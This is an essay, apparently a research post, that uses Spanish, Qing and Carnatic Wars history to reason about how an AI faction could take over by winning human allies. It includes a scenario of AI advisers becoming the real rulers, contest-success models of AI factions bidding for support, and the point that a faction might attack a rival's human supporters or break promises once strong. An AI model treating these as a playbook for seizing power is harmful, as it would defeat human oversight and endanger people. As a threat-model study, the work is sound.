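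The people of Jiangyin had been ready to obey a foreign dynasty and pay it taxes, but they revolted when it ordered men to shave their heads. Confucian teaching held that people receive their hair from their parents and must not damage it. Unlike a tax, the order also made each man display his submission. This appealed to Dorgon because soldiers could tell at a glance who had submitted. But once every man in a street had shaved, nobody could tell which of his neighbours had done so willingly. The order provoked revolts in cities the Qing had already won, and the Qing withstood them because enough Chinese commanders stayed on their side to put the revolts down.

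Those commanders then became a danger to the Qing. Li Chengdong, who had massacred the people of Jiading during the hair-cutting revolts, thought his rewards were too small and went back to the Ming in 1648. The Qing let Wu Sangui govern the south-west almost as his own kingdom. When the Kangxi emperor moved to take it away in 1673, Wu rebelled and called on the Chinese to throw out the Manchus. But he had opened the pass to them and, in 1662, executed the last serious Ming claimant, so he was a poor figurehead for Ming loyalists. Many Chinese officials and soldiers stayed with the Qing, who won in 1681 and ruled until 1912.

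### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, used the Spanish conquests to challenge the view that an AI system would need godlike powers to take over the world. He added a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three men started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and quarrelled with other Europeans throughout.

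Technology helped the conquistadors, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would have conquered Mexico on their own, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience, such as knowing whom to ally with and which promises they could safely break. In his follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he notes that Pizarro had spoken to Cortés beforehand, whereas the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs.

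An AI system might have a similar advantage from intelligence instead of experience, and it would not need unlimited powers of persuasion. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. The advisers become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. In this scenario, the AIs would badly need willing support at first, but only from one side of a human conflict.

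Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive, not proof. He argues that he did not cherry-pick them, because three such conquests from one small region within a few years can hardly be a coincidence, and because the conquistadors had few failures. But Dyck's review includes some failures. Pedro de Alvarado's expedition to Ecuador in 1534 ransacked the communities it passed through, lost many people in the snow of the Andes, and found that a rival had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but lost it within thirty years. A fair estimate of how often small forces succeed would have to count such ventures.

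Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main reason for the American conquests. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had replaced Moctezuma. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded the point, adding that a small force could win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso had won without help from plague. In Mexico, smallpox had also ravaged Tlaxcala and killed some of its leaders, and by the account Kokotajlo read, Cortés had controlled the country for months before the disease arrived. Kokotajlo thought that without smallpox, Cortés's chance of winning would definitely have been more than 10 per cent and possibly more than 50.

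The part about Cortés's early control is the weakest. It relies on William Prescott's 1843 history, and Dyck complains that many accounts of the conquest rework Cortés's own letters. Cortés wrote those letters to a king whose approval he needed, so he had an obvious reason to describe Moctezuma as a puppet. Afonso's case avoids this problem, but he wanted ports, which a fleet can hold without governing the country behind them. His case is better evidence that a small force can seize valuable places than that it can rule a large population.

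Prior disorder is harder to dismiss. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and the Qing crossed into China weeks after China's emperor had died, so their success is weak evidence that a stable country could be conquered the same way. But civil wars and bitter rivalries are fairly common, and a patient faction could wait for one or try to start one.

Some historians reject the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered an empire. In Dyck's summary, Stefan Rinke sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region, who used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Matthew Restall now regrets writing of "native allies", because local leaders often initiated the alliances. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans got what they had wanted, the destruction of Tenochtitlan.

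A critic put a similar point to Kokotajlo, arguing that the Spaniards had toppled two young and unpopular empires with local help and that most people did not come under their control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is how much time the losers have to resist. In his view, once nobody can throw the invaders out, they have in effect conquered the country, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive.

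The historians and Kokotajlo can both be right. The historians show that the Spaniards did not win by themselves, so they are a poor example of what a thousand people can do alone. But this supports Kokotajlo's picture of a faction that wins through other people's wars. The Tlaxcalans judged their old enemy correctly but were less able to judge what would happen after victory, when more and more Spaniards arrived.

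### Why some allies kept their rewards

Allies who had given similar help fared very differently. Tlaxcala sent delegations to Spain, and in 1535 Charles V promised never to hand it to a private lord. Its council kept lobbying for privileges, and *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* links this campaign to the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a huge painting of about 1552 that shows Tlaxcalans and Spaniards fighting side by side. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* lists rewards that allies received, including a coat of arms, steel swords for proven warriors and, in rare cases, horses for local leaders. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of documents about Tlaxcala's privileges that runs from 1732 to 1808.

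Allies who moved with the Spaniards could also do fairly well. Matthew (2012), in *Memories of Conquest*, follows the descendants of warriors from central Mexico and Oaxaca who invaded Guatemala in the 1520s and settled there. The colonial government treated them as Indians, but because their ancestors had been conquerors, they had privileges that their Maya neighbours lacked. The Kaqchikel, a Maya people who had helped Alvarado against their K'iche' rivals, got much less. They revolted in 1524 after he demanded gold, and one of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led a second uprising in the 1530s.

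How well an ally served does not explain these differences. Huejotzingo's council claimed that its people had welcomed the Spaniards without a fight and never deserted them, whereas the Tlaxcalans had attacked the Spaniards first and often run away. Yet Huejotzingo became part of Cortés's estates. In about 1560 royal officials raised its yearly money tribute from 2,050 pesos to 14,800, in addition to maize. The council told the king that its nobles now ate and dressed like commoners and asked for relief, which he did not grant.

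Tlaxcala probably got better terms because it was larger and because the Spaniards could not have recovered without it in 1520. It also remained useful to the Crown, for which about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north in 1591 to settle a dangerous frontier in return for freedom from tribute and the right to ride horses. The Cañari guards in Cuzco and the Mexican settlers in Guatemala likewise helped the Spaniards control other peoples.

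Huejotzingo's experience suggests another explanation. In 1529 and 1530, while Cortés was away, Spanish administrators forced the town to pay excessive taxes. It sued them with Cortés's support, and *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531* records that it won in Mexico and again in Spain. In 1538 the king ruled that it should get back two thirds of what they had taken. The Crown did not trust its officials and was willing to restrain them. But when the town protested about its tribute thirty years after the abuse, it lost because that tribute now belonged to the king, and nobody could make the Crown restrain itself.

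Being too powerful could be as dangerous for an ally as being useless. Manco and Wu Sangui were among the most valuable allies any conqueror had, but Manco had a claim to the whole empire and Wu had an army. Tlaxcala wanted to keep its land and status, which the Crown could grant without risking its own position. The safest allies seem to have been those who stayed useful, could appeal to someone above the people exploiting them, and could not replace their ruler. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most. None of them removes the commitment problem, since the Crown could still have changed its mind.

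### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Spaniards had to court allies largely because they were so few. Every soldier Cortés lost was hard to replace, and his men could not grow food while besieging a city. If the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours had stopped bringing maize, the siege would have ended within weeks. An AI faction might run millions of copies of itself. It might still depend on engineers for electricity and repairs, but it would not need farmers. It would also have less use for someone like Malintzin, because it would already speak the languages and might know a good deal about local politics.

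Conquerors also still needed people after they had won. A Spanish lord's wealth came mostly from the tribute and labour that local people owed him, so land without people was worth little. The Qing needed Chinese tax officials in 1850 as much as they had in 1650. Local elites could therefore expect their grandchildren to be useful to the rulers too, which made a conqueror's promises somewhat credible. A faction's human allies could not expect the same if it was building machines to replace them. They might resemble the Tlaxcalans in 1520, when the Spaniards depended on them for survival, but they would become unnecessary much sooner.

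Many conquerors also wanted heirs. Alvarado had children with Luisa Tecuilhuatzin, the daughter of a Tlaxcalan ruler, and her family could hope that their grandchildren would belong to the new ruling class. Marriage gave each side some stake in the other's future. An AI faction could not have children with its human allies, so they would have to find another way to tie its interests to theirs.

The conquerors' need for labour gave Spanish lords a reason to want their subjects to survive, but it also led the conquerors to drive people into mines and raise tribute until towns like Huejotzingo could hardly pay. A faction that needed no workers would have no reason to do this, but it would also lack the lords' reason for wanting people to survive.

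## French and British backing of rival claimants in the Carnatic Wars

In the mid-eighteenth century, the French and British East India companies backed rival princes in a series of wars over the Carnatic, a region on the south-east coast of India. The companies were competing with each other for local allies, whereas Cortés and the Qing seldom had to compete with another foreign power for theirs. Of all the historical cases, this one is the closest to a contest between two superhuman factions that both still need people.

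The Mughal emperors in Delhi had conquered much of the south in the late seventeenth century, but by the 1740s they had little power there. Their governors still ruled in the emperor's name but passed their posts to relatives. The most powerful was the nizam, who governed the inland Deccan and later Hyderabad state. The nawab of the Carnatic was in theory his subordinate. The French company had its headquarters at Pondicherry and the British company had its main southern settlement at Madras, both fortified ports on the nawab's coast. Both companies had come to buy cotton cloth, and each kept some soldiers to protect the trade.

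### Two disputed thrones

Nizam ul-Mulk, the first nizam, died in June 1748. His second son, Nasir Jang, took his place, but a grandson, Muzaffar Jang, claimed it too.

The nawab of the Carnatic also had a weak claim to his position. A dynasty called the Nawayats had ruled the region until 1744, when a soldier murdered the last Nawayat ruler, a boy (Wibulsilp 2019, *Nawabi Karnatak*, a history of the state). The nizam gave the post to the boy's regent, Anwaruddin, whom some people suspected of arranging the murder. Chanda Sahib, a Nawayat general, had been a hostage of the Marathas, a rival power from western India, since 1741. He returned aiming to win back the throne for his family.

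Chanda Sahib and Muzaffar Jang agreed to help each other, so Nasir Jang and Anwaruddin did the same. As claimants died, their relatives replaced them:

| Throne | Allied with the French | Allied with the British |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | Muzaffar Jang, then his uncle Salabat Jang | Nasir Jang, then his elder brother Ghazi-ud-Din |
| The Carnatic | Chanda Sahib, then his son Raza Sahib | Anwaruddin, then his son Muhammad Ali |

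### Why each company took a side

The French had already fought Anwaruddin in 1746. Britain and France were at war in Europe, and the French attacked Madras although he had told both companies to keep the peace in his territory. He sent about 10,000 men against them. Wibulsilp recounts that 230 Frenchmen and 700 sepoys (Indian soldiers drilled and armed in the European way) easily beat this army. The French then came to believe that Anwaruddin's family favoured the British and that their own position on the coast was getting worse. A nawab who owed them his throne would solve this problem.

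Joseph-François Dupleix, the French governor, also had a personal example to follow. According to *The Power of Parwanas* (Hodges and Chatterjee, 2022), his predecessor Dumas had sheltered Carnatic nobles during a Maratha invasion and received the revenues of several villages as his own property. An earlier nawab had granted the French the right to mint rupees, and Dumas showed off the document in Paris. He became a nobleman, a company director and a very rich man. Dupleix had managed the villages for him, so he knew how much such a grant could be worth.

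The British backed Muhammad Ali mainly because they feared a French victory. If the French installed both the nizam and the nawab, they could shut British traders out of the region. Anwaruddin's family had also helped the British against the French in the previous war. Even so, the British at first gave Muhammad Ali only half-hearted help. He offered them the valuable district of Poonamallee, promised to pay the whole cost of the war, and threatened to make a deal with the French if they refused, which Wibulsilp thinks came close to blackmail.

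Britain and France made peace in 1748, so neither country's East India company could easily justify attacking the other. But each could say it was only helping an Indian ruler against rebels, provided that its candidate was the lawful ruler and the other company's was not.

### From Ambur to the peace of 1763

Chanda Sahib and Muzaffar Jang invaded first and met Anwaruddin at Ambur on 3 August 1749. About 400 French soldiers and 2,000 sepoys made up a small part of their army. Anwaruddin, who was in his seventies, died in the battle. His family's court chronicle, the *Tuzak-i Walajahi*, blames traitors in his army, and Wibulsilp agrees that bribery and treachery did more than fighting to decide the battle. The chronicler had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a French victory. But changing sides was a normal way to gain power in the region, and many people saw it as making a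 new alliance rather than as treason.

Nasir Jang came south in 1750 with a huge army and confirmed Muhammad Ali as nawab. A mutiny among French officers left Muzaffar Jang without their troops, and he surrendered to Nasir Jang. The French then plotted with three Afghan nobles in Nasir Jang's army, who killed him in December during a French attack on his camp. Muzaffar Jang, who had been held prisoner, became nizam and celebrated his accession at Pondicherry in January 1751.

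Dupleix sent Charles de Bussy, one of his best officers, to escort the new nizam, Muzaffar Jang, home with a force of French soldiers and sepoys. Within weeks, the Afghan nobles who had killed Nasir Jang killed Muzaffar Jang too. The French quickly helped enthrone Salabat Jang, a brother of Nasir Jang, and Bussy stayed in the Deccan to keep him in power.

In the Carnatic, Muhammad Ali held little more than Trichinopoly, a fortress town in the south. Chanda Sahib defeated him and his British allies at Volkondah in July 1751, according to History of War's *Second Carnatic War, 1749-54*, and besieged them in the town. According to the court chronicle, Chanda Sahib had 60,000 men, surely an exaggeration, and Muhammad Ali fell so ill that two thirds of his soldiers deserted.

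Most of Chanda Sahib's army was at Trichinopoly, so his capital, Arcot, was poorly defended. Robert Clive, a young British company clerk turned officer, took it with a small force at the end of August. He held it for about fifty days with some 200 men against an army that Wibulsilp puts at around 15,000. History of War credits Clive with the plan, but Wibulsilp attributes it to Muhammad Ali, one of whose generals accompanied Clive.

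The fighting at Arcot drew troops away from Trichinopoly and showed neighbouring rulers that the British might be a match for the French. A prince of Mysore, the kingdom to the west, lent Muhammad Ali an enormous sum and brought 10,000 infantry and more than 5,000 hired Maratha horsemen at his own expense. Muhammad Ali had promised him Trichinopoly in return. The rulers of Tanjore and Pudukkottai also sent troops. By June 1752 the French and Chanda Sahib, who had been besieging Trichinopoly, were under siege themselves. The French force surrendered, and Chanda Sahib gave himself up to the general from Tanjore, who had him beheaded.

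Muhammad Ali then refused to hand over Trichinopoly, and he had probably never meant to hand it over. Mysore and its Maratha horsemen joined the French in 1753, and the fighting around the town dragged on. Dupleix's superiors in Paris, alarmed by the cost, recalled him in 1754. That October, his successor agreed a truce with the British under which both companies would stay out of the princes' quarrels. Mysore's army went home in April 1755 without the town or its money. Muhammad Ali kept the Carnatic, and Bussy's troops stayed with Salabat Jang.

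The truce lasted only until Britain and France went to war again in 1756. The new French commander, the comte de Lally, called Bussy back from the Deccan in 1758 and besieged Madras, but gave up in February 1759 when British ships arrived with reinforcements. On 22 January 1760, Eyre Coote beat him at Wandiwash, where each side had roughly 2,000 Europeans, who did most of the fighting. The British then blockaded Pondicherry by land and sea until it surrendered in January 1761. The 1763 peace treaty returned the town to France but required the French to recognise Muhammad Ali as lawful nawab. It also named Salabat Jang lawful ruler of the Deccan, although another of his brothers, Nizam Ali, had already deposed him.

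### Written grants as a currency

A parwana was a written order or grant in Mughal form from an authority below the emperor, whose own orders were called farmans. Nobles had long used parwanas to instruct officials or grant privileges, such as the right to a village's taxes. Hodges and Chatterjee argue that in the struggle for Hyderabad and the Carnatic, ambitious princes came to trade parwanas for military support. They call this "parwana politics".

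In January 1751 Muzaffar Jang badly needed French troops, so he granted Dupleix the island of Divi, off the port of Masulipatnam, and ordered local landlords and officials to hand over the taxes they collected there. The grant, a written order called a parwana, had almost everything a Mughal official would expect, including a large round seal with the emperor's name at the top. But such grants normally required at least continued loyalty, and this one required nothing from Dupleix. The two men had in effect made a treaty exchanging soldiers for revenue and written it down as a lord's reward to his servant.

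The grant depended on Muzaffar Jang's authority, because another nizam could give Divi to someone else. Accepting it therefore gave Dupleix a financial reason to keep Muzaffar Jang in power, or at least to find a successor who would honour his promises. Salabat Jang's minister, Raghunath Das, understood this, and when Muzaffar Jang died, he took a pile of papers from his pocket to show the French that Salabat Jang would confirm all their concessions and add new ones. Some went to Dupleix and his wife personally, but they gave these up to the company once they learned that the revenues were much smaller than promised.

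For the same reason, each side disputed the authority of those who had issued the other's grants and looked for better issuers for its own. Muhammad Ali's parwanas came from Nasir Jang, who was dead, so he appealed to the emperor, asking the British to send his letters by sea to Bengal and on to Delhi. In March 1751 he received a farman appointing Ghazi-ud-Din as nizam, along with a letter in which Ghazi-ud-Din authorised him to govern the Carnatic. When Salabat Jang offered him safe passage out of Trichinopoly, Muhammad Ali could reply that Salabat Jang was not the real nizam. Dupleix mocked his "collection of parwanas", although in private he seems to have accepted that they were valid. He then told Bussy to get a farman for the French as well.

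Few of the Europeans could read Persian, and they cared a great deal about how the documents looked. Dupleix did not want copies that resembled "rags of papers". When Salabat Jang received a splendid farman, Dupleix asked for a copy of the same size, with gold in the same places, to show in Europe.

Ceremony mattered to Indian audiences too. A nizam was supposed to receive a farman, or imperial order, in a special tent and hold it above his head. According to a hostile account, in 1752 Salabat Jang feared his supporters would desert him for his brother. When an ordinary letter arrived from a courtier in Delhi, he had the tent put up, went inside with the usual ceremony and let it be known that the emperor had sent him orders. The display worked much like a coup leader's radio broadcast, because all his nobles could see it and they could not easily check the letter.

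He put on such displays for the French as well. He made sure French officers were present when he received letters from the emperor, then assured them that their own farman would come soon. This gave them good reason to leave their troops with him while they waited.

A document could be useful even if its holder distrusted it. In May 1751 the French judged one of Salabat Jang's farmans to be a fake, but they went on supporting him and asking for his parwanas, because they needed him to be the nizam and had nothing to gain from questioning his title. Their own farman finally reached Pondicherry in 1752, soon after Chanda Sahib's death. Dupleix brought it into the town with music, gifts and a procession, and many people thought the ceremony was a comedy. He boasted about the quality of the paper because the emperor had praised French friendship with Salabat Jang without mentioning any of the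 territory the French hoped to keep.

The French took their documents to peace talks at Sadras, a Dutch town, in 1754. Muttukrishna, a translator for the British, noticed that the seal on the farman bore a date about thirty years too early. Dupleix later claimed that the mistake was only on the copy. The British delegates privately thought that Dupleix's contact in Delhi had cheated him, but they told the raja of Tanjore that the document was a fraud. The British had not brought any grants of their own, and during the talks the governor of Madras wrote urgently to Muhammad Ali for copies.

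Grants could also lose authority when too many were issued. By early 1753 one parwana, or written grant, in Salabat Jang's name recognised Muhammad Ali, while the French were circulating others against him. The raja of Tanjore asked which he should obey. Dupleix tried to make Murtaza Ali Khan, a powerful fort commander, the next nawab, and asked Bussy in code for a parwana naming the commander as Dupleix's deputy, but Murtaza Ali Khan started dealing with the British instead.

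Historians disagree about how much the documents influenced Indian rulers. Hodges and Chatterjee note that Muhammad Ali's side used Ghazi-ud-Din's parwana to help win over Mysore and Tanjore. Wibulsilp argues that local powers cared much more about who was winning and what they could gain, and that princes claimed imperial support whether or not they had it. In Wibulsilp's view, Muhammad Ali wanted Mughal recognition mainly to impress the British, whose officials had to defend their actions to directors in London. Mysore's behaviour fits Wibulsilp's account better. Its prince wanted Trichinopoly, committed his army after the British success at Arcot, and changed sides when Muhammad Ali refused to pay. A parwana may still have given him a respectable reason for a choice he had made on other grounds.

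### What foreign backing bought

Chanda Sahib and Muzaffar Jang could hardly have won their thrones without the French, but neither ruled for long. Muzaffar Jang had been nizam for about two months when nobles in his own camp killed him, despite the many French soldiers nearby. Chanda Sahib controlled most of the Carnatic for a year and a half but never took Trichinopoly. Ghazi-ud-Din, who also claimed the Deccan, died in 1752 before he could take it over.

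Salabat Jang did better, reigning for about eleven years, and French troops protected him for the first seven. To pay for the troops, he gave the French the Northern Circars, a group of rich coastal districts. After Bussy left, the British seized Masulipatnam and Salabat Jang switched to their side, but they did not stop Nizam Ali from deposing him a few years later.

Dupleix lost his post and spent much of the rest of his life trying to make the French company repay money he said he had spent on the war. Wibulsilp reports that the company never recovered its earlier trade and stopped operating in 1769. Muhammad Ali was the only original contender still in power, and he owed money to almost everyone who had helped him.

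### Why Muhammad Ali and the British won

Drilled infantry made the companies attractive allies. The battle of 1746 had shown what a few hundred such soldiers could do, and the British later won more famous victories in northern India. By Wibulsilp's figures, 3,000 company troops beat 50,000 at Plassey in 1757, and 7,000 beat 40,000 at Buxar in 1764, though at Plassey one of the opposing commanders had made a deal with the British and much of the larger army hardly fought. Company soldiers received regular pay and obeyed whichever officer was in charge, so they did not scatter when a leader died, the way bands of followers often did. But the French had drilled infantry before the British, and most of the men in both companies' forces were Indian recruits, so the new way of fighting better explains why princes paid so much for European help than why one company defeated the other.

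Sea power better explains the French defeat after 1756. British ships saved Madras and helped starve Pondicherry. The French fleet left the coast in 1759 and did not come back, so Lally could not replace the men he lost. The British also had more money, partly because Plassey had given them access to Bengal's wealth. Lally could not pay his soldiers, and they mutinied a few months before Wandiwash.

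The navy mattered less in 1751 and 1752, when Britain and France were officially at peace. Muhammad Ali survived because he found other people to pay for his war and because the British kept sending troops. His debts made it harder for the British to stop, and the Mysore prince also hesitated before breaking with him, for fear of losing what he had lent. In 1753 the Madras council concluded that it must support Muhammad Ali "to the utmost extremity", partly because it hoped to get its money back and partly because it expected the French to take Arcot if he fell. By Wibulsilp's account, the British had by then largely stopped caring whether the emperor recognised him.

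Legitimacy seems to have been less important than any of these. Early in 1751, Chanda Sahib had the sitting nizam's recognition, and many local officials had joined him, some out of loyalty to his dynasty and others because he looked like the winner. He was still defeated at Trichinopoly. Muhammad Ali received his best title after the fighting. In 1765 Clive arranged for the emperor Shah Alam, whom the British had just defeated at Buxar, to issue a farman that made the Carnatic hereditary in Muhammad Ali's family and independent of the nizam. The nizam accepted that independence in 1768, after losing a war against the British and the nawab.

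Titles had some value, since princes sent costly gifts to Delhi for them and people do not usually forge documents that nobody values. But a claimant's recognition, money and military success tended to come together, so it is hard to tell how many officials a parwana persuaded on its own. It probably helped most by making people choose sooner and for less money, and it could do little for a prince who had run out of troops.

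### Muhammad Ali's debts and his hired army

Wibulsilp argues that Muhammad Ali, whom many historians have called a British puppet, was an ambitious ruler who tried to use the company for his own purposes and often succeeded. He wanted to subdue local chiefs, conquer Tanjore, take the throne of Mysore and hold a court worthy of the Mughals. By the 1770s he governed more territory than any earlier nawab of the Carnatic.

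Debt was one of the main tools that Muhammad Ali, the nawab of Arcot, used to win support inside the British East India Company. From about the mid-1760s he borrowed mostly from company officers and private British merchants in Madras, and no longer from Indian bankers. He accepted very high interest rates and sometimes signed bonds for money nobody had lent him, as a disguised gift. His creditors could expect repayment only if he kept his throne and revenues, so they had a reason to take his side. The historian N. S. Ramaswami was the first to stress that he did this on purpose.

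In Wibulsilp's view, the nawab's main mistake concerned the army. In the mid-1760s he agreed to pay for battalions of sepoys that the company would train and command, assuming that an army he paid for would be his. The directors in London wanted these men to feel no loyalty to him. According to Wibulsilp, they told Madras to dress the sepoys differently from his other troops, pay them through a British official and conceal from them that the nawab was supplying the money.

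He found out otherwise in 1769, when Madras made peace with Mysore although he wanted to keep fighting. In 1771 he asked for three battalions to use in a quarrel with Tanjore, and the governor refused. "Surely they are mine as I pay them," he complained. He got his way for a time by promising money to the governor, the council and his creditors. The joint army marched on Tanjore later that year but stopped before conquering it, perhaps because the raja was paying bribes too. In 1773, after more promises, it took Tanjore for him.

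Muhammad Ali also tried to build an army that the company could not control. He hired British officers away from it with better pay and ranks, smuggled in European weapons through other ports, and had muskets and guns made in his palace at Trichinopoly. He proposed that battalion commanders pay their own sepoys, presumably because he thought individual commanders would be easier to win over than the Madras council. When he wanted to worry the British, he was friendly to French and Dutch representatives. But after 1763 the French were much too weak to replace the British, so the threat of turning to them was far less effective than it had been in 1750.

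Nawab Muhammad Ali's successes at Madras helped turn London against him. The directors ordered the return of Tanjore to its raja, and the new governor, Lord Pigot, carried this out in 1776. More than 150 Europeans in Madras had claims on the nawab, many of which he had promised to pay from Tanjore's revenues. Most of the council arrested Pigot, who died in captivity the next year. Many people suspected the nawab of helping to arrange the coup, but nobody proved it, and he did not get Tanjore back.

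In 1777 he had to borrow 400,000 pagodas, or £160,000, to pay his mutinous troops, and agree to disband 9,000 of his infantry. Some British officers suspected he was pretending to be poor so that the company would give him Tanjore. Wibulsilp thinks they may have been right, since he was still investing in trade. She also doubts that debt was the main reason for his decline before the 1780s. But he needed loyal troops of his own more than almost anything else, so it seems at least as likely that he really was short of money.

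When Mysore invaded in 1780, Muhammad Ali, the nawab, could not defend the Carnatic without the East India Company. In December 1781 he handed over its revenues to the company for five years, keeping one sixth for himself. Lord Macartney, the new governor of Madras, used this agreement to break up the nawab's remaining private army. Macartney allowed him a single regiment of 500 cavalry, transferred many of the other soldiers to the company and treated those who refused as mutineers. Muhammad Ali appealed to Warren Hastings, the governor-general in Bengal, who took his side, but Macartney ignored Hastings's orders.

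Parliament tightened its control over the company in 1784. Officers who took private rewards from an Indian ruler now faced a greater risk of corruption charges, which made it much harder for Muhammad Ali to buy their support. He recovered his revenues, but under a treaty of 1787 he had to pay 1.2 million pagodas a year towards his debts and another 900,000 for defence. If he fell behind, the company could take over whole districts until it had collected what he owed. It could also make him ask permission before negotiating with any other state.

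Muhammad Ali, the nawab the British had backed, died in 1795. When his son and successor died in 1801, the British asked the heir to give up the government of the Carnatic. He refused, so they gave the title to a cousin who was willing to sign. The British could now choose a claimant because he agreed to have no army, whereas fifty years earlier the rival companies had needed to win over one who had an army. They kept a nawab with a pension and a court until 1855, when the last one died without a son and they absorbed the state.

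### People with little to trade

The rivalry made anyone who controlled a fort, an army or a large sum of money worth courting. Even minor fort commanders benefited a little. Nizam ul-Mulk had confirmed them in office with small sheets of paper, without an envelope. Hodges and Chatterjee note that in 1749 Chanda Sahib's side sent them grants in elaborate covers to show respect.

Neither side appealed to farmers, who paid taxes to whoever collected them. A prince could promise a village's revenue to a French governor or a British creditor without asking anyone who lived there. *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis* argues that company servants created and inflated the nawab's debts through fraud, and that the crushing burden of repaying them fell on the peasants of Tamil Nadu. So Muhammad Ali bought British support largely with money from people who had no say in the bargain.

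Soldiers had more influence, because they could desert or mutiny when they weren't paid. The company carefully controlled who handed the sepoys their wages, which shows how seriously it took their loyalty. Skilled workers could sometimes move. Wibulsilp describes weavers who fled new company rules into the nawab's districts. The company asked him to have them seized, and he began to look into their complaints. But his army depended on the company, which told him to send the weavers back to work at once.

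## How rivalry between factions changes the price of support

Muhammad Ali got better terms from the British while he could still have sided with the French. People might likewise get more from an AI faction if it had a rival. A sole ruler can ignore anyone it neither needs nor fears, but a faction with a rival also has to consider what those people could do for the other side.

### What support adds to the odds

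Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and war often use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. The best-known one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form it works like a raffle in which each unit of strength buys one ticket. If the two sides have strengths A and B, the first side's chance of winning is:

A / (A + B)

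Suppose, using invented numbers, that two factions each have machines worth 50 units of strength, and that popular support adds 20 units to whichever side gets it. That side then has 70 units against 50. If each side's chance of victory equals its share of the total strength, the supported side has a 58.3 per cent chance and its rival 41.7 per cent, a gap of 16.7 percentage points.

The gap also limits how much either faction would offer for people's support. Suppose victory is worth 100. A faction that wins people over can expect 58.3, and one that loses them to its rival can expect 41.7, so each should be willing to offer up to 16.7. If both offer that much, each faction ends up with 41.7 and people get the remaining 16.7. A faction with no rival would offer nothing, since it would win without their support.

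If each faction's machines grow to 500 units while human support still adds 20, the odds become 51 to 49 and the gap falls to about 2 points. People can do as much as before, but their help makes little difference to factions ten times stronger. Even so, if the factions were fighting over the whole Earth, 2 per cent of it could be worth a fortune.

A faction that loses the bidding for human support might become dangerous to people. If it killed or disabled its rival's human supporters, its chance of winning at strength 50 would rise from 41.7 back to 50 per cent. Rivalry therefore gives a faction reason both to court people and to attack those who side with its rival.

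The decline in the value of people's support depends on the assumption that they add a fixed amount to a faction's strength. This may be about right for soldiers with rifles. But if people ran the power stations, each new machine would need their electricity, and their support might be worth more as the machines multiplied. If their support always raised a faction's strength by 40 per cent, the odds would stay at 58.3 to 41.7 however large the factions grew.

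### When a small advantage decides the contest

Tullock's full formula raises each side's strength to a power, m:

A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The raffle is the case where m is 1. If m is 10, small advantages matter much more. When each faction has machines worth 500 units, the one with human support has a 59.7 per cent chance of winning, and the gap between the factions is about 19 points instead of 2. Growth still reduces the value of support, but more slowly, and the gap does not fall to 2 points until each faction has 5,000 units.

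Support stays valuable in this version only if the factions are nearly equal. If one has 500 units and the other 400, the weaker faction would win about 15 per cent of the time with people on its side and 7 per cent of the time with people against it. If the weaker faction had only 250 units, its chance would be well under 1 per cent either way, and neither faction would have much reason to offer people anything for their support.

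*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes how the exponent can be interpreted as a measure of noise. When it is close to zero, the outcome is almost a lottery, and when it is very high, the stronger side nearly always wins. A contest between AI factions would be more like a lottery if luck could easily overturn a lead, for example because an undiscovered software flaw might cripple either side. The stronger faction would be much more likely to win if a small lead tended to grow. For example, a faction with slightly more computing power might find its rival's security holes first, use them to seize more computers, and then find more holes even faster.

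Nobody knows what the exponent would be for such a contest. Jia and Skaperdas note that very few studies have estimated these formulas even for ordinary wars, partly because good data on battles are scarce.

The formula itself may also be wrong. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two strengths, not their ratio:

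1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k sets how much a given difference matters. With k at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer used in his examples, an extra 20 units give a faction a 69 per cent chance of winning whether its machines are worth 50 units or 5,000. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose effectiveness, while the difference formula suited wars with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Machines might not tire, but AI systems would have many places to hide if they could copy themselves to computers around the world.

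People would not necessarily benefit from a contest that small advantages could decide. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) argues that because success makes further success easier, one side is likely to end up dominant unless force is fairly indecisive. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) similarly concludes that rivals can go on without a ruler only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. So the contests in which factions would offer the most for a little help may also end soonest, leaving people to collect most of their reward from a winner that no longer has a rival.

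### Promises that the winner could break

It is hard to trust a promise from someone who will later be strong enough to break it. This is known as the commitment problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* illustrates a simple version with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheated customer can go elsewhere next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the one who broke the promise.

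Fearon also shows how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. Suppose people and an AI faction are dividing something worth 1 a year for ever, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. People would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 10 per cent chance from next year on, and fighting would reduce their payoff by 0.5.

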